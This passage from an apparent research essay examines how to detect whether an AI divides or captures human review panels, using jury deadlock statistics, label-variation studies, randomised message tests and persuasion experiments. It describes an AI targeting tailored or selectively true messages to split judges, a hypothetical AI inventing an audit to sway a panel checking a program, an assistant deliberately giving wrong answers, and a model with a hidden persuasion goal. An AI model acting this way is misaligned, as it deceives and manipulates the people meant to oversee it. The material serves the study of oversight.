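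Panels that run out of time have no decision time, but leaving them out would hide the slowest ones. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, solves this by recording that such a panel took at least an hour. A longer discussion isn't necessarily worse, though, because an AI that points out a real problem will also slow a panel down.

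The final vote also shows which way jurors moved. In one burglary trial in the 2002 study, seven jurors favoured acquittal at the first ballot, but by the end nine favoured conviction. At least four jurors had changed sides, yet the jury counts as hung, just like one that began and ended at 6 to 6.

If an AI had argued for conviction in such a case, counting deadlocks would not show how close it came to winning, but comparing the final votes with those of control panels could.

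### How many panels an experiment needs

Deadlocks are uncommon, so measuring a change in their rate takes many panels. Suppose an AI doubles the rate from 6 to 12 per cent. A standard formula for the number of panels needed in each arm of the experiment is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the deadlock rates without and with the AI. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Here the formula gives

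n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

With five judges on each panel, that is about 3,500 people across the two arms. By comparison, the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three.

Each panel either deadlocks or doesn't, so 71 panels of five judges provide only 71 observations, even though they contain 355 people. An experiment with 71 panels in each arm would have about a 24 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

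Recording decision times reduces the number of panels an experiment needs. Under the assumptions used for the table of time limits, a survival analysis of those times would need about 215 panels in each arm instead of 353. Researchers who count only deadlocks would need about 313 panels in each arm with a 30-minute limit and about 1,200 with a two-hour limit.

The formula also assumes that one panel's result doesn't help predict another's. If hundreds of panels judge the same ten items, a few close items could produce most of the deadlocks, and the results might not apply to other items. A better design uses many items and gives each one to a panel in each arm, so that the AI's panels don't get harder items by chance.

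## Disagreement that needs no AI to explain it

Juries hung at very different rates in different courts long before AI existed, and some items divide people who have read nothing but the item. A panel judging such an item may split even if the AI behaves well. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, as the AI judges did on MNLI and SNLI. Dataset developers usually assumed that each pair of sentences had one right answer and that a majority vote would remove labellers' mistakes.

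### Fifty judges for one pair of sentences

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption on pairs from five collections. Fifty people rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The researchers discarded 14 people whose ratings hardly matched anyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

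If people disagree only because they make mistakes, their ratings should cluster around a single value. For each pair, the researchers held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about a fifth had a second cluster with more than 20 per cent of the weight. If these clusters had only reflected who happened to answer, the extra curves would have made the predictions worse, but they seldom did. For one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

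Raters disagreed more when they were given more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two words, the same words in two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Some of the increase could be fatigue, since longer texts take more effort to read. However, the evidence for separate clusters of ratings also grew between words and sentences, and random mistakes would not produce clusters. An AI that explains its work at length may therefore split judges by giving them more to interpret, so a control panel of judges should read a neutral text of similar length.

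### A second group of a hundred

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Kohli later tested AI judges mostly on items from this dataset, ChaosNLI.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they checked the quality of the labels with items that had obvious answers rather than by agreement. Newcomers had to get five out of five right, then at least 75 per cent of a short training set. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and people who fell below 75 per cent on the checks could not continue. Many items still divided the people who passed. One asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the vote was 50 to 50 between "follows" and "neither".

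The researchers then recruited 100 different people to label a random sample of 200 items from each of the three collections. They compared the two groups' labels using a distance that ranges from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1. The average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, roughly what two random samples of 100 from the same population would give. The best language models of the time were 0.21 to 0.31 away from the human labels. A separate group can therefore reproduce how an item divides people, which is why control panels can estimate it.

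Small panels are much less predictable. For two of the collections, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed. The most common label among 100 later labellers differed from the original majority on 25 per cent of these items in one collection and 32 per cent in the other. In one case, three of the original five had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the later 100 said this doesn't follow. If a panel of five reverses a close decision after meeting an AI, the reversal alone is weak evidence of capture.

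Items like these also make accuracy harder to define. Kohli warns that on divisive items, the majority label among the 100 may be only the more popular answer rather than the correct one.

Researchers who want to leave out divisive items can identify them much better by giving them to people who have not interacted with the AI than by examining their wording. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested whether disagreement could be predicted from words that affect what a sentence implies, such as "not", "every", "most" and "only". Across 3,113 ChaosNLI items, these features explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in how much people disagreed. Most of those items were already contentious, which may have made the differences harder to predict.

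### Four causes of honest disagreement

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that arise because people genuinely disagree, a question is subjective, or several answers are plausible. For a panel that checks an AI's work, it helps to separate four causes of disagreement.

| Cause | If the same person judges again, alone | Another way to detect it |
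|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The verdict often changes at random | Include items with obvious answers |
| Ambiguity | It may change, but not if the person notices only one reading | Ask for every acceptable verdict, with reasons |
| Different values | It usually stays the same | Ask what the person counted as better or worse |
| Different information | It stays the same until the person learns more | Give everyone the same facts and vote again |

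People can disagree about an ambiguous item without any of them feeling unsure. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels for an item, but 83 per cent of responses contained only one. Most of the variation came from differences between people who each gave a clear answer. People may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13 per cent of the same dataset, so even judges who vote 5 to 0 may have read the item differently.

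Judges can also apply different standards without realising it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of judges asked to pick the more "helpful" answer. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. These judges may agree on values, and clearer instructions could end their disagreement.

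### Asking the same person twice

People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI answers, then compare them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 59 per cent of those where their first preference had been slight. Experts can be inconsistent too. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier findings that pathologists who re-examined a biopsy after six months repeated their diagnosis 92 per cent of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53 per cent for benign tissue with abnormal cells.

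Repeated judgements show whether a split panel contains settled camps or people who keep changing their minds. Suppose a judge votes yes on an item with probability q, and q differs from judge to judge. If the votes are independent, the chance that a judge votes the same way twice is q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over all the judges and subtracting the chance that two different judges agree leaves

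self-agreement − agreement between judges = 2 × variance of q

If every judge votes at random between yes and no, two judges agree 50 per cent of the time, and each judge repeats their own earlier answer 50 per cent of the time, so the difference is zero. If half the judges always vote yes and the other half always vote no, two judges picked at random still agree 50 per cent of the time, but each judge repeats their own answer 100 per cent of the time. A single round of voting would look the same in both cases. Judges who remember their first answer will seem more settled than they are, so the two rounds should be some time apart.

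Ratings of faces show the same contrast. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that people's ratings of how dominant a stranger looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79. People therefore had stable personal views about dominance and mostly shared views about gender.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of judgments to separate mistakes from real differences. Four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. They stood by 89 per cent of their own. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that the people who gave them no longer accepted.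 It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that at least two of the other three people accepted.

Mistakes therefore explained part of the disagreement, but a good deal remained. The figure of 0.69 probably overstates how much was error, because a rule that requires support from others also removes sincere minority views. People had also read everyone else's reasons before the second round, so some may have noticed their own mistakes and others may have been persuaded. A study of AI influence should have judges repeat their verdicts before they see any new arguments.

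Inconsistent judges can change what a panel decides. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed people who gave inconsistent ratings, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of the changes.

Asking judges the same question twice can expose carelessness and wavering, but it can't show where a settled opinion came from. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass this consistency test. A judge whom an AI convinced last week will also pass, because they now sincerely hold that opinion.

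### Excess division

Since most of these causes also affect panels that never meet the AI, researchers can subtract their effect. Excess division is the disagreement in panels that met the AI minus the disagreement in control panels that judged the same items. Researchers can measure disagreement as the share of pairs of judges who differ or the share of panels that deadlock.

Suppose 15 of 30 exposed panels deadlock, compared with 6 of 30 control panels. The rates are 50 and 20 per cent, so excess division is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

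√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) = 0.117

which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 53 points. The AI probably made deadlock more common, but the true effect could be small or very large.

The comparison depends on both sets of panels judging the same items. Suppose 10 per cent of panels deadlock on clear items and 60 per cent on divisive ones, whether or not an AI is involved. If 30 control panels got 24 clear items and 6 divisive ones, about 6 panels (20 per cent) would deadlock. If 30 exposed panels got 6 clear items and 24 divisive ones, about 15 (50 per cent) would. The uneven mix of items would account for the whole 30-point difference.

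Control panels should also work to the same timetable as exposed panels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for the sentiment of tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another. For tweets with more than a day between the first and last label, kappa was 0.33 lower. The delay may not have caused the disagreement, because the longest delays came in later batches, when the annotators were also busy with academic work. But if exposed judges voted in one sitting and control judges over several weeks, researchers could easily mistake the effects of the schedule for those of the AI.

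Even with well-matched controls, an average across items can hide the AI's influence. Suppose an AI raises the share of judges who vote yes from 20 to 40 per cent on one item and from 60 to 80 per cent on another. The chance that two judges disagree rises from 32 to 48 per cent on the first item and falls from 48 to 32 per cent on the second. Average excess division is therefore zero, although the AI changed a fifth of the votes on each item. Reporting the items separately would show both changes.

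Two judges who are equally likely to vote yes can disagree at most half the time on average, so an AI can't further divide a large group that is already split 50 to 50. Items on which control panels mostly agree leave more room to detect division.

### Handing out messages at random

Excess division shows that exposed panels disagreed more, but not which judges the AI moved. To identify them, researchers could look at what the judges in each camp have in common. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, did something similar with the VariErr judgements, estimating how much the chance of accepting a label depended on the item, the label's writer, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. On the scale of their model, the variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Some judges were stricter than others, and some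 pairs consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict.

Those figures are rough because they come from only four people. Chew and colleagues also warn that such patterns don't prove that people hold different but equally valid views. Two judges may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. On an exposed panel, they may also agree because an AI told them the same thing.

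Random assignment could separate that last explanation from the others. The following test is a proposal that no published study appears to have tried on a panel. Each judge first votes independently. The AI then writes several messages about each item, for example one arguing for yes and one for no, and a lottery decides which judge gets which. Some judges get a neutral summary. Everyone votes again in private before any discussion.

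A judge's second rating can then be broken down as

rating = overall average + item + judge + judge's own view of the item + message + noise

Research on first impressions uses most of the same terms. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* separates what listeners agree on about a voice from each listener's own reaction to it. It treats a listener's generally high or low ratings as ambiguous, because they may only reflect how that person uses the scale. One rating per item isn't enough to separate a judge's own view from noise, so *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* models repeated ratings of some images, along with the effect of having seen them before. In the proposed test, the independent ballots would supply the repetition, and judges given the neutral summary would show how much votes change on a second look.

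In this example, 100 judges start split 50 to 50 on one item. Half of each camp gets a message for yes, and the other half gets one for no. The example omits the neutral group for simplicity. The last three columns give possible results of the second vote.

| Earlier vote | Message | Yes votes: camps follow messages | Yes votes: camps follow earlier views | Yes votes: some of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
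| Yes | For yes | 23 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Yes | For no | 2 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| No | For yes | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| No | For no | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| All judges | | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Variance explained by message | | 71% | 0% | 10% |
| Variance explained by earlier vote | | 0% | 71% | 36% |

The final vote is 50 to 50 in all three cases, so excess division is zero in each. In the first case, however, the AI's messages completely re-sorted the judges between the two sides. In the second, the messages had no effect, and the judges stayed on their original sides.

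Variance shares can make a large effect look minor. In the mixed case, a share of 10 per cent corresponds to a 32-point gap in votes, with 66 per cent of the judges who got the message for yes voting yes, compared with 34 per cent of those who got the message for no. A gap of that size could decide many close votes, so researchers should report it alongside the shares.

The lottery also lets researchers check whether the result was luck. They can shuffle the record of who got which message thousands of times and count how often a shuffled record separates yes votes from no votes at least as well as the real one. If this almost never happens, the messages had an effect.

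An AI can widen a disagreement even when judges divide along their earlier views. Suppose two groups of judges rate a claim 60 and 40 out of 100, and a single message pushes the first group to 90 and the second to 10. Everyone is on the same side as before, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 80. Debates had a similar effect on the GPT-5.2 judges who had been given opposite beliefs. We can say that the whole split was there before only if the judges who read the neutral summary are just as far apart.

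### Disagreement that politeness had hidden

An AI's message might also bring out a disagreement that already existed. Many jurors went along with verdicts they would not have reached alone, and an AI that pointed out a weakness in the majority's case could have given them the confidence to hold out. Their juries would then have hung because of the AI, even though it had not changed anyone's opinion.

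Private ballots cast just before discussion can help show whether the AI persuaded judges or made them less willing to give way. If judges exposed to the AI and control judges disagree equally often in private, but exposed panels deadlock more, the AI has probably made people less willing to give way. If exposed judges also disagree more in private, it has changed some opinions. Whether a panel is better off with its disagreements in the open depends on what counts as acceptable influence, which cannot be determined by measuring division.

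A message may also divide judges because it contains something true that only some of them have been told. The random-message test would correctly show that the message caused the split, but the judges would be disagreeing because they had different information. If the split remains after everyone has seen the same facts, the judges may weigh those facts differently, or the earlier message may still be influencing them. A fresh panel that sees only the facts, as suggested for minority captures, would help distinguish these two explanations.

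### When nobody has kept a control panel

An organisation that uses an AI for all its reviews may have no unexposed panels left. It could keep some by choosing one panel in ten by lottery to work without the AI. If 50 per cent of 270 exposed panels and 20 per cent of 30 unexposed panels deadlocked, the interval for the difference would be about 14 to 46 percentage points, narrower than with 30 panels of each kind.

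A panel that judges an AI's own work has to see that work. But control panels could see it without the AI's explanation, or with an explanation from someone who has no stake in the verdict. Comparing the panels would measure the influence of the AI's explanation, but not of anything persuasive in the work itself.

Older records are a weaker substitute. An organisation could compare its deadlock rate with the rate before it adopted the AI, but the items, the judges and their workload may all have changed since. In a public dataset, at least the items stay the same. Nie and colleagues published their ChaosNLI labels in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so researchers could have a new panel judge the same items with an AI's help and compare its split with the original one. New control judges would still help show whether people now read the items differently. But those judges may consult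 a chatbot on their own, which would make them resemble the exposed judges and hide part of the AI's effect.

### When the AI chooses whom to tell what

Assigning arguments to judges by lottery removes the targeting that a real AI might rely on. In the voting models of Chan and colleagues, a persuader gained by sending each voter a different message as part of a coordinated plan. An AI that knows the judges' earlier views could likewise send each judge the argument most likely to work. Random assignment measures how the arguments affect a typical judge, so it could badly underestimate their effect on judges chosen to receive them.

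Records of an AI that chooses which judges get which arguments can't show whether its messages or the judges' earlier views divided the panel. If it sends arguments for yes to judges who already lean toward yes, and arguments for no to the rest, the votes will match both the messages and the earlier views.

Researchers could instead have the AI write a message for each judge on every panel, then randomly choose half of the panels and shuffle the messages among their members. Both halves would read the same kinds of messages, but only in the unshuffled half would every judge get the one written for them. If those panels deadlock or adopt the AI's preferred answer more often, the targeting made the difference. The messages must not mention a judge's name or past remarks, because a judge who receives a message obviously meant for someone else may dismiss it, which would exaggerate the effect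 of targeting.

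## Deciding which AI influence is acceptable

Random assignment can show that an AI changed a panel's decision, and excess division can show that it left the judges further apart, but neither shows that the AI did anything wrong. Researchers have judged influence by three standards: whether people's judgements became more accurate, whether the AI used deceptive or manipulative means, and whether people changed their views as they would have after an informed discussion.

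### More accurate judgements

People set up panels to get answers right. If panels that interact with an AI are right more often than comparable panels that don't, they are doing their job better, whatever the AI's style of argument. Anyone with an answer key can apply this standard without defining manipulation.

Researchers have tested AI facilitators on hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds part of the evidence and the group has to pool it to find the best option. In a hiring task by Córdova and colleagues, groups chose among three candidates with ten attributes each. Everyone saw four of each candidate's attributes, and each member saw two more in private. The best candidate had four exceptional attributes and the other two had three each, but only one of the best candidate's four was visible to everyone. The AI facilitator either addressed the whole group or messaged members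 privately, and both versions raised the rate of correct consensus equally.

The published odds ratios for unanimous voting make it possible to work out what happened in the remaining groups.

| Outcome | Without AI (46 groups) | With AI (92 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 (33%) | 52 (57%) |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 (17%) | 23 (25%) |
| Not unanimous | 23 (50%) | 17 (18%) |

Most of the gain came from groups agreeing more often. Among unanimous groups, 65 per cent were right without the AI and 69 per cent with it. Unanimous mistakes also became more common, though this could be due to chance. Whether the AI helped therefore depends partly on how bad a wrong consensus is compared with no consensus. If failing to agree counts as zero, the AI helped unless a wrong consensus does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A hiring committee might accept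 the risk of more unanimous mistakes in exchange for more correct decisions, but a panel deciding whether an AI system is safe to release might not.

The AI had no preferred candidate, so it did not capture these groups, even though the results resemble capture. The experiment is therefore a useful check on any proposed measure of capture, because a measure that finds capture here is faulty.

The AI's devil's-advocate role could easily distort such a measure. When a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, the AI argued for a rival candidate. These messages reached 56 per cent of people in the private version and 76 per cent in the public one. If a researcher assumed that the AI preferred whichever rival it had argued for, they would count a group that switched to that candidate as captured. It is safer to establish the AI's preference separately, from its instructions or from the choices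 it makes when it decides alone.

A measure that never finds capture would also pass this check, so a useful measure must detect a real attack too. The trivia games in which an AI assistant began giving wrong answers on purpose could test this.

### Better discussions without better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran a larger hidden-profile experiment in which 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city's score was its number of favourable facts minus its number of unfavourable ones. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but the facts each member started with favoured the runner-up. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, and the rest had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o.

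| Help | Every member added a new fact | Best city led on the facts mentioned | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help (p < 0.001), but they did not make better decisions. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant (p = 0.42). With 70 groups in each of the two conditions, the AI's effect on correct decisions could be anything from a 23-point drop to a 6-point gain.

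One likely reason the two experiments had different results is that every member in the city task began by favouring the same wrong option, while in the hiring task one member's information already pointed to the right candidate. Groups in the city task also seemed to give more weight to facts about the runner-up. An extra point for the runner-up was associated with almost twice as large a shift in the odds between the two cities as an extra point for the best city.

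The right answer was also less clear in Alsobay and colleagues' study. Their scoring assumes, as they acknowledge, that people interpret the facts as intended and weigh them equally, but a group that cared more about weather than tourism could reasonably have picked another city. Córdova and colleagues, by contrast, told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional attributes.

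If we judge only by accuracy, the AI in the city task achieved nothing, even though it got more people to contribute what they knew. As described earlier, accuracy scores also require known answers and can make manipulation look like help.

### Honest means

A panel's verdict is useful because the judges have assessed the work for themselves. If an AI bypasses their reasoning, the verdict reflects the AI's preference, even when the verdict is right. Developers can evaluate how an AI influenced the judges without knowing the correct verdict, and they can do so before the AI has misled anyone outside a test.

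Google DeepMind's 2026 study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that people can examine, and it succeeds only if those reasons hold up. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

The researchers measured how often an AI used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their views. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people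 or invent information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

Another AI model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of responses from the other version.

The more manipulative version was not consistently more persuasive. On public policy, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of four outcomes, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version more often strengthened views people already held, but it did not reverse more views or lead more people to invest their bonus. It did reverse more views about supplements. The results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two countries, so findings from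 one population of judges may not apply to another.

People changed their views less often when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned others or led people to doubt their own surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. An AI might also appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

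Counting an AI's tactics cannot replace measuring its influence. But an AI that lies to judges has done something wrong even if their verdicts don't change, and a measure based only on verdicts would not detect the lie.

### Honest messages that divide a panel

The DeepMind study tested people one at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that it only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. On a panel, checking each message separately could miss the most important part of the AI's strategy, which is what it chooses to tell each judge. Suppose an AI tells two judges about a program's speed and three others about its security problems. Every statement is true and no message contains a manipulative tactic, yet the AI may have divided the information this way to split the panel. A reviewer would have to read all five conversations together to notice.

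A strict rule about honest means could also count against the helpful facilitator in the hiring task. It was instructed to sound natural and not say what type of intervention it was making, so it argued for rival candidates without saying it was playing devil's advocate. One participant in the private version complained that it "had different responses for every group member". However, it was also instructed to stick to facts and invent nothing, and members could check its arguments against their own information. That is closer to DeepMind's description of rational persuasion than to manipulation. Labelling the devil's-advocate messages would remove the main objection, but the experiment did not test whether labelled messages would work as well.

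The EU's AI Act considers both the means of influence and its result. One of its bans, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies when these techniques impair a person's or group's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment.

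The condition about a decision people would not otherwise have taken is close to the definition of capture used here. But tricking a panel into a harmless decision would not meet the requirement of significant harm. The wording also leaves unclear whether an AI that only stops a panel from deciding has caused it to "take a decision".

### What people would think after an informed discussion

When nobody knows the right answer and people disagree about which tactics are manipulative, researchers can ask what people would have concluded if they had learned more and heard both sides. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "full-consideration" attitudes for the views people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe these directly, but deliberative polls try to get closer to them. A random sample of citizens gives its views,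 reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then gives its views again.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls from 2019 to 2023 to judge the influence of AI models. It took 65 proposals from the polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot design. 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models, none of which was told to persuade them. Three quarters of them discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel.

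Proposals that gained support after the AI conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the polls. This association was significant for both political (p = 0.02) and chatbot (p = 0.01) proposals. There was no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel instead. Hewitt and colleagues take the association as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable. The six models had similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated some conversations as much more accurate or enjoyable than others.

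Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring people's views closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's views fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after they talked to an AI. The evidence that the AI conversations increased the spread is weak, because the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

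### Why matching the polls does not clear an AI

An association across proposals means that the average shifts tended to rise and fall together, but they could still have differed in size or even in direction. The following example uses three proposals and two hypothetical AI systems.

| Proposal | Change in the poll | With an AI that exaggerates | With an AI that favours approval |
|---|---|---|---|
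| 1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

The changes in both AI columns correlate perfectly with those in the poll, even though one AI triples every shift and the other pushes every proposal two points toward approval. The second kind of influence would be especially worrying in a panel that checks an AI's own work.

An AI could also follow the polls on 64 proposals and push hard against them on the one it cared about, with little effect on the overall association. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one and are particularly concerned about any that benefit the company that made the model.

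An AI can divide a panel even when the panel's average rating of a proposal exactly matches the one an informed discussion would produce. Suppose five judges each rate a proposal 5 out of 10. After an informed discussion, they would all rate it 6. If they instead talked separately to an AI, they would rate it 10, 10, 6, 2 and 2. The average rises by one point in both cases. If a rating above 5 counts as a yes, the judges would approve the proposal unanimously after the discussion but split 3 to 2 after talking to the AI. If a decision required four of the five votes, the split panel would deadlock.

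The comparison with a poll therefore has to include how far apart people are and, for panels, what they decide. One way to do this is to add reference panels, which judge the same items after reading balanced evidence, questioning experts and having plenty of time to talk. Unlike control panels, they show what judges would have decided if better informed.

In the earlier example of capture, 60 of 100 panels that met the AI chose its preferred answer, compared with 35 of 100 control panels. If 62 of 100 reference panels chose that answer, the AI probably moved decisions in a direction the judges would have accepted after learning more. If only 33 did, its influence would be much harder to defend. Such comparisons are imprecise, because with 100 panels of each kind, the true rates could differ by about 15 points even if the observed rates were 60 and 62 per cent.

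Reference panels are also an imperfect standard. Someone has to choose the evidence and the experts, and may leave out something important that the AI knows. Discussion can also distort views. Luskin and colleagues describe concerns that it makes people's views too alike, pushes groups toward extremes or moves everyone toward the views of more advantaged members. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* also warns that groups can become more extreme, using juries that award damages as an example. Reference panels should therefore vote privately before and after discussion, as other panels do.

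### When the standards disagree

The same influence can pass one test and fail another. The first two cases in this table are the hidden-profile experiments, and the others are hypothetical.

| Case | More accurate? | Honest means? | Same result as an informed panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps groups choose the best job candidate | Yes | Mostly, but it did not label its devil's-advocate messages | More often than without the AI |
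| AI gets people to share facts about cities, but decisions do not improve | No clear change | Yes | Often not |
| AI gives true but one-sided evidence and the panel gets the answer wrong | No | Every statement is true, but the selection misleads | No |
| AI honestly explains a conflict of values and the panel splits | There is no right answer | Yes | Yes, if informed panels also split |
| AI lies and the panel gets the answer right | Yes | No | Yes |

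In the last and hardest case, five judges are reviewing a program with a serious hidden flaw, and they favour approving it by 3 to 2. To get the program rejected, an AI makes up an outside audit that found the flaw. Two judges believe the AI and change their votes, so the panel rejects the program by 4 to 1. The decision is right, and judges with enough time to examine the program would have made the same one.

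The two judges did not find the flaw or see any real evidence of it. The same invented audit could have persuaded them to reject a sound program. A panel is meant to provide an independent check on the AI, and their votes did not add one. Someone who cares only about results could still say the lie was justified, especially if the flaw would have hurt people.

It helps to judge the panel's decision separately from the AI's conduct. A fresh panel with real evidence of the flaw could confirm that rejecting the program was right. The AI's lie would still be an unacceptable way to get that result, and a reason to distrust what it tells other panels.

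Researchers can also test whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on the truth by having it argue for the right answer with some panels and the wrong answer with others. The COVID-19 consultants described earlier moved judges about as far when arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one, so a judge's agreement with them was weak evidence that their answer was right.
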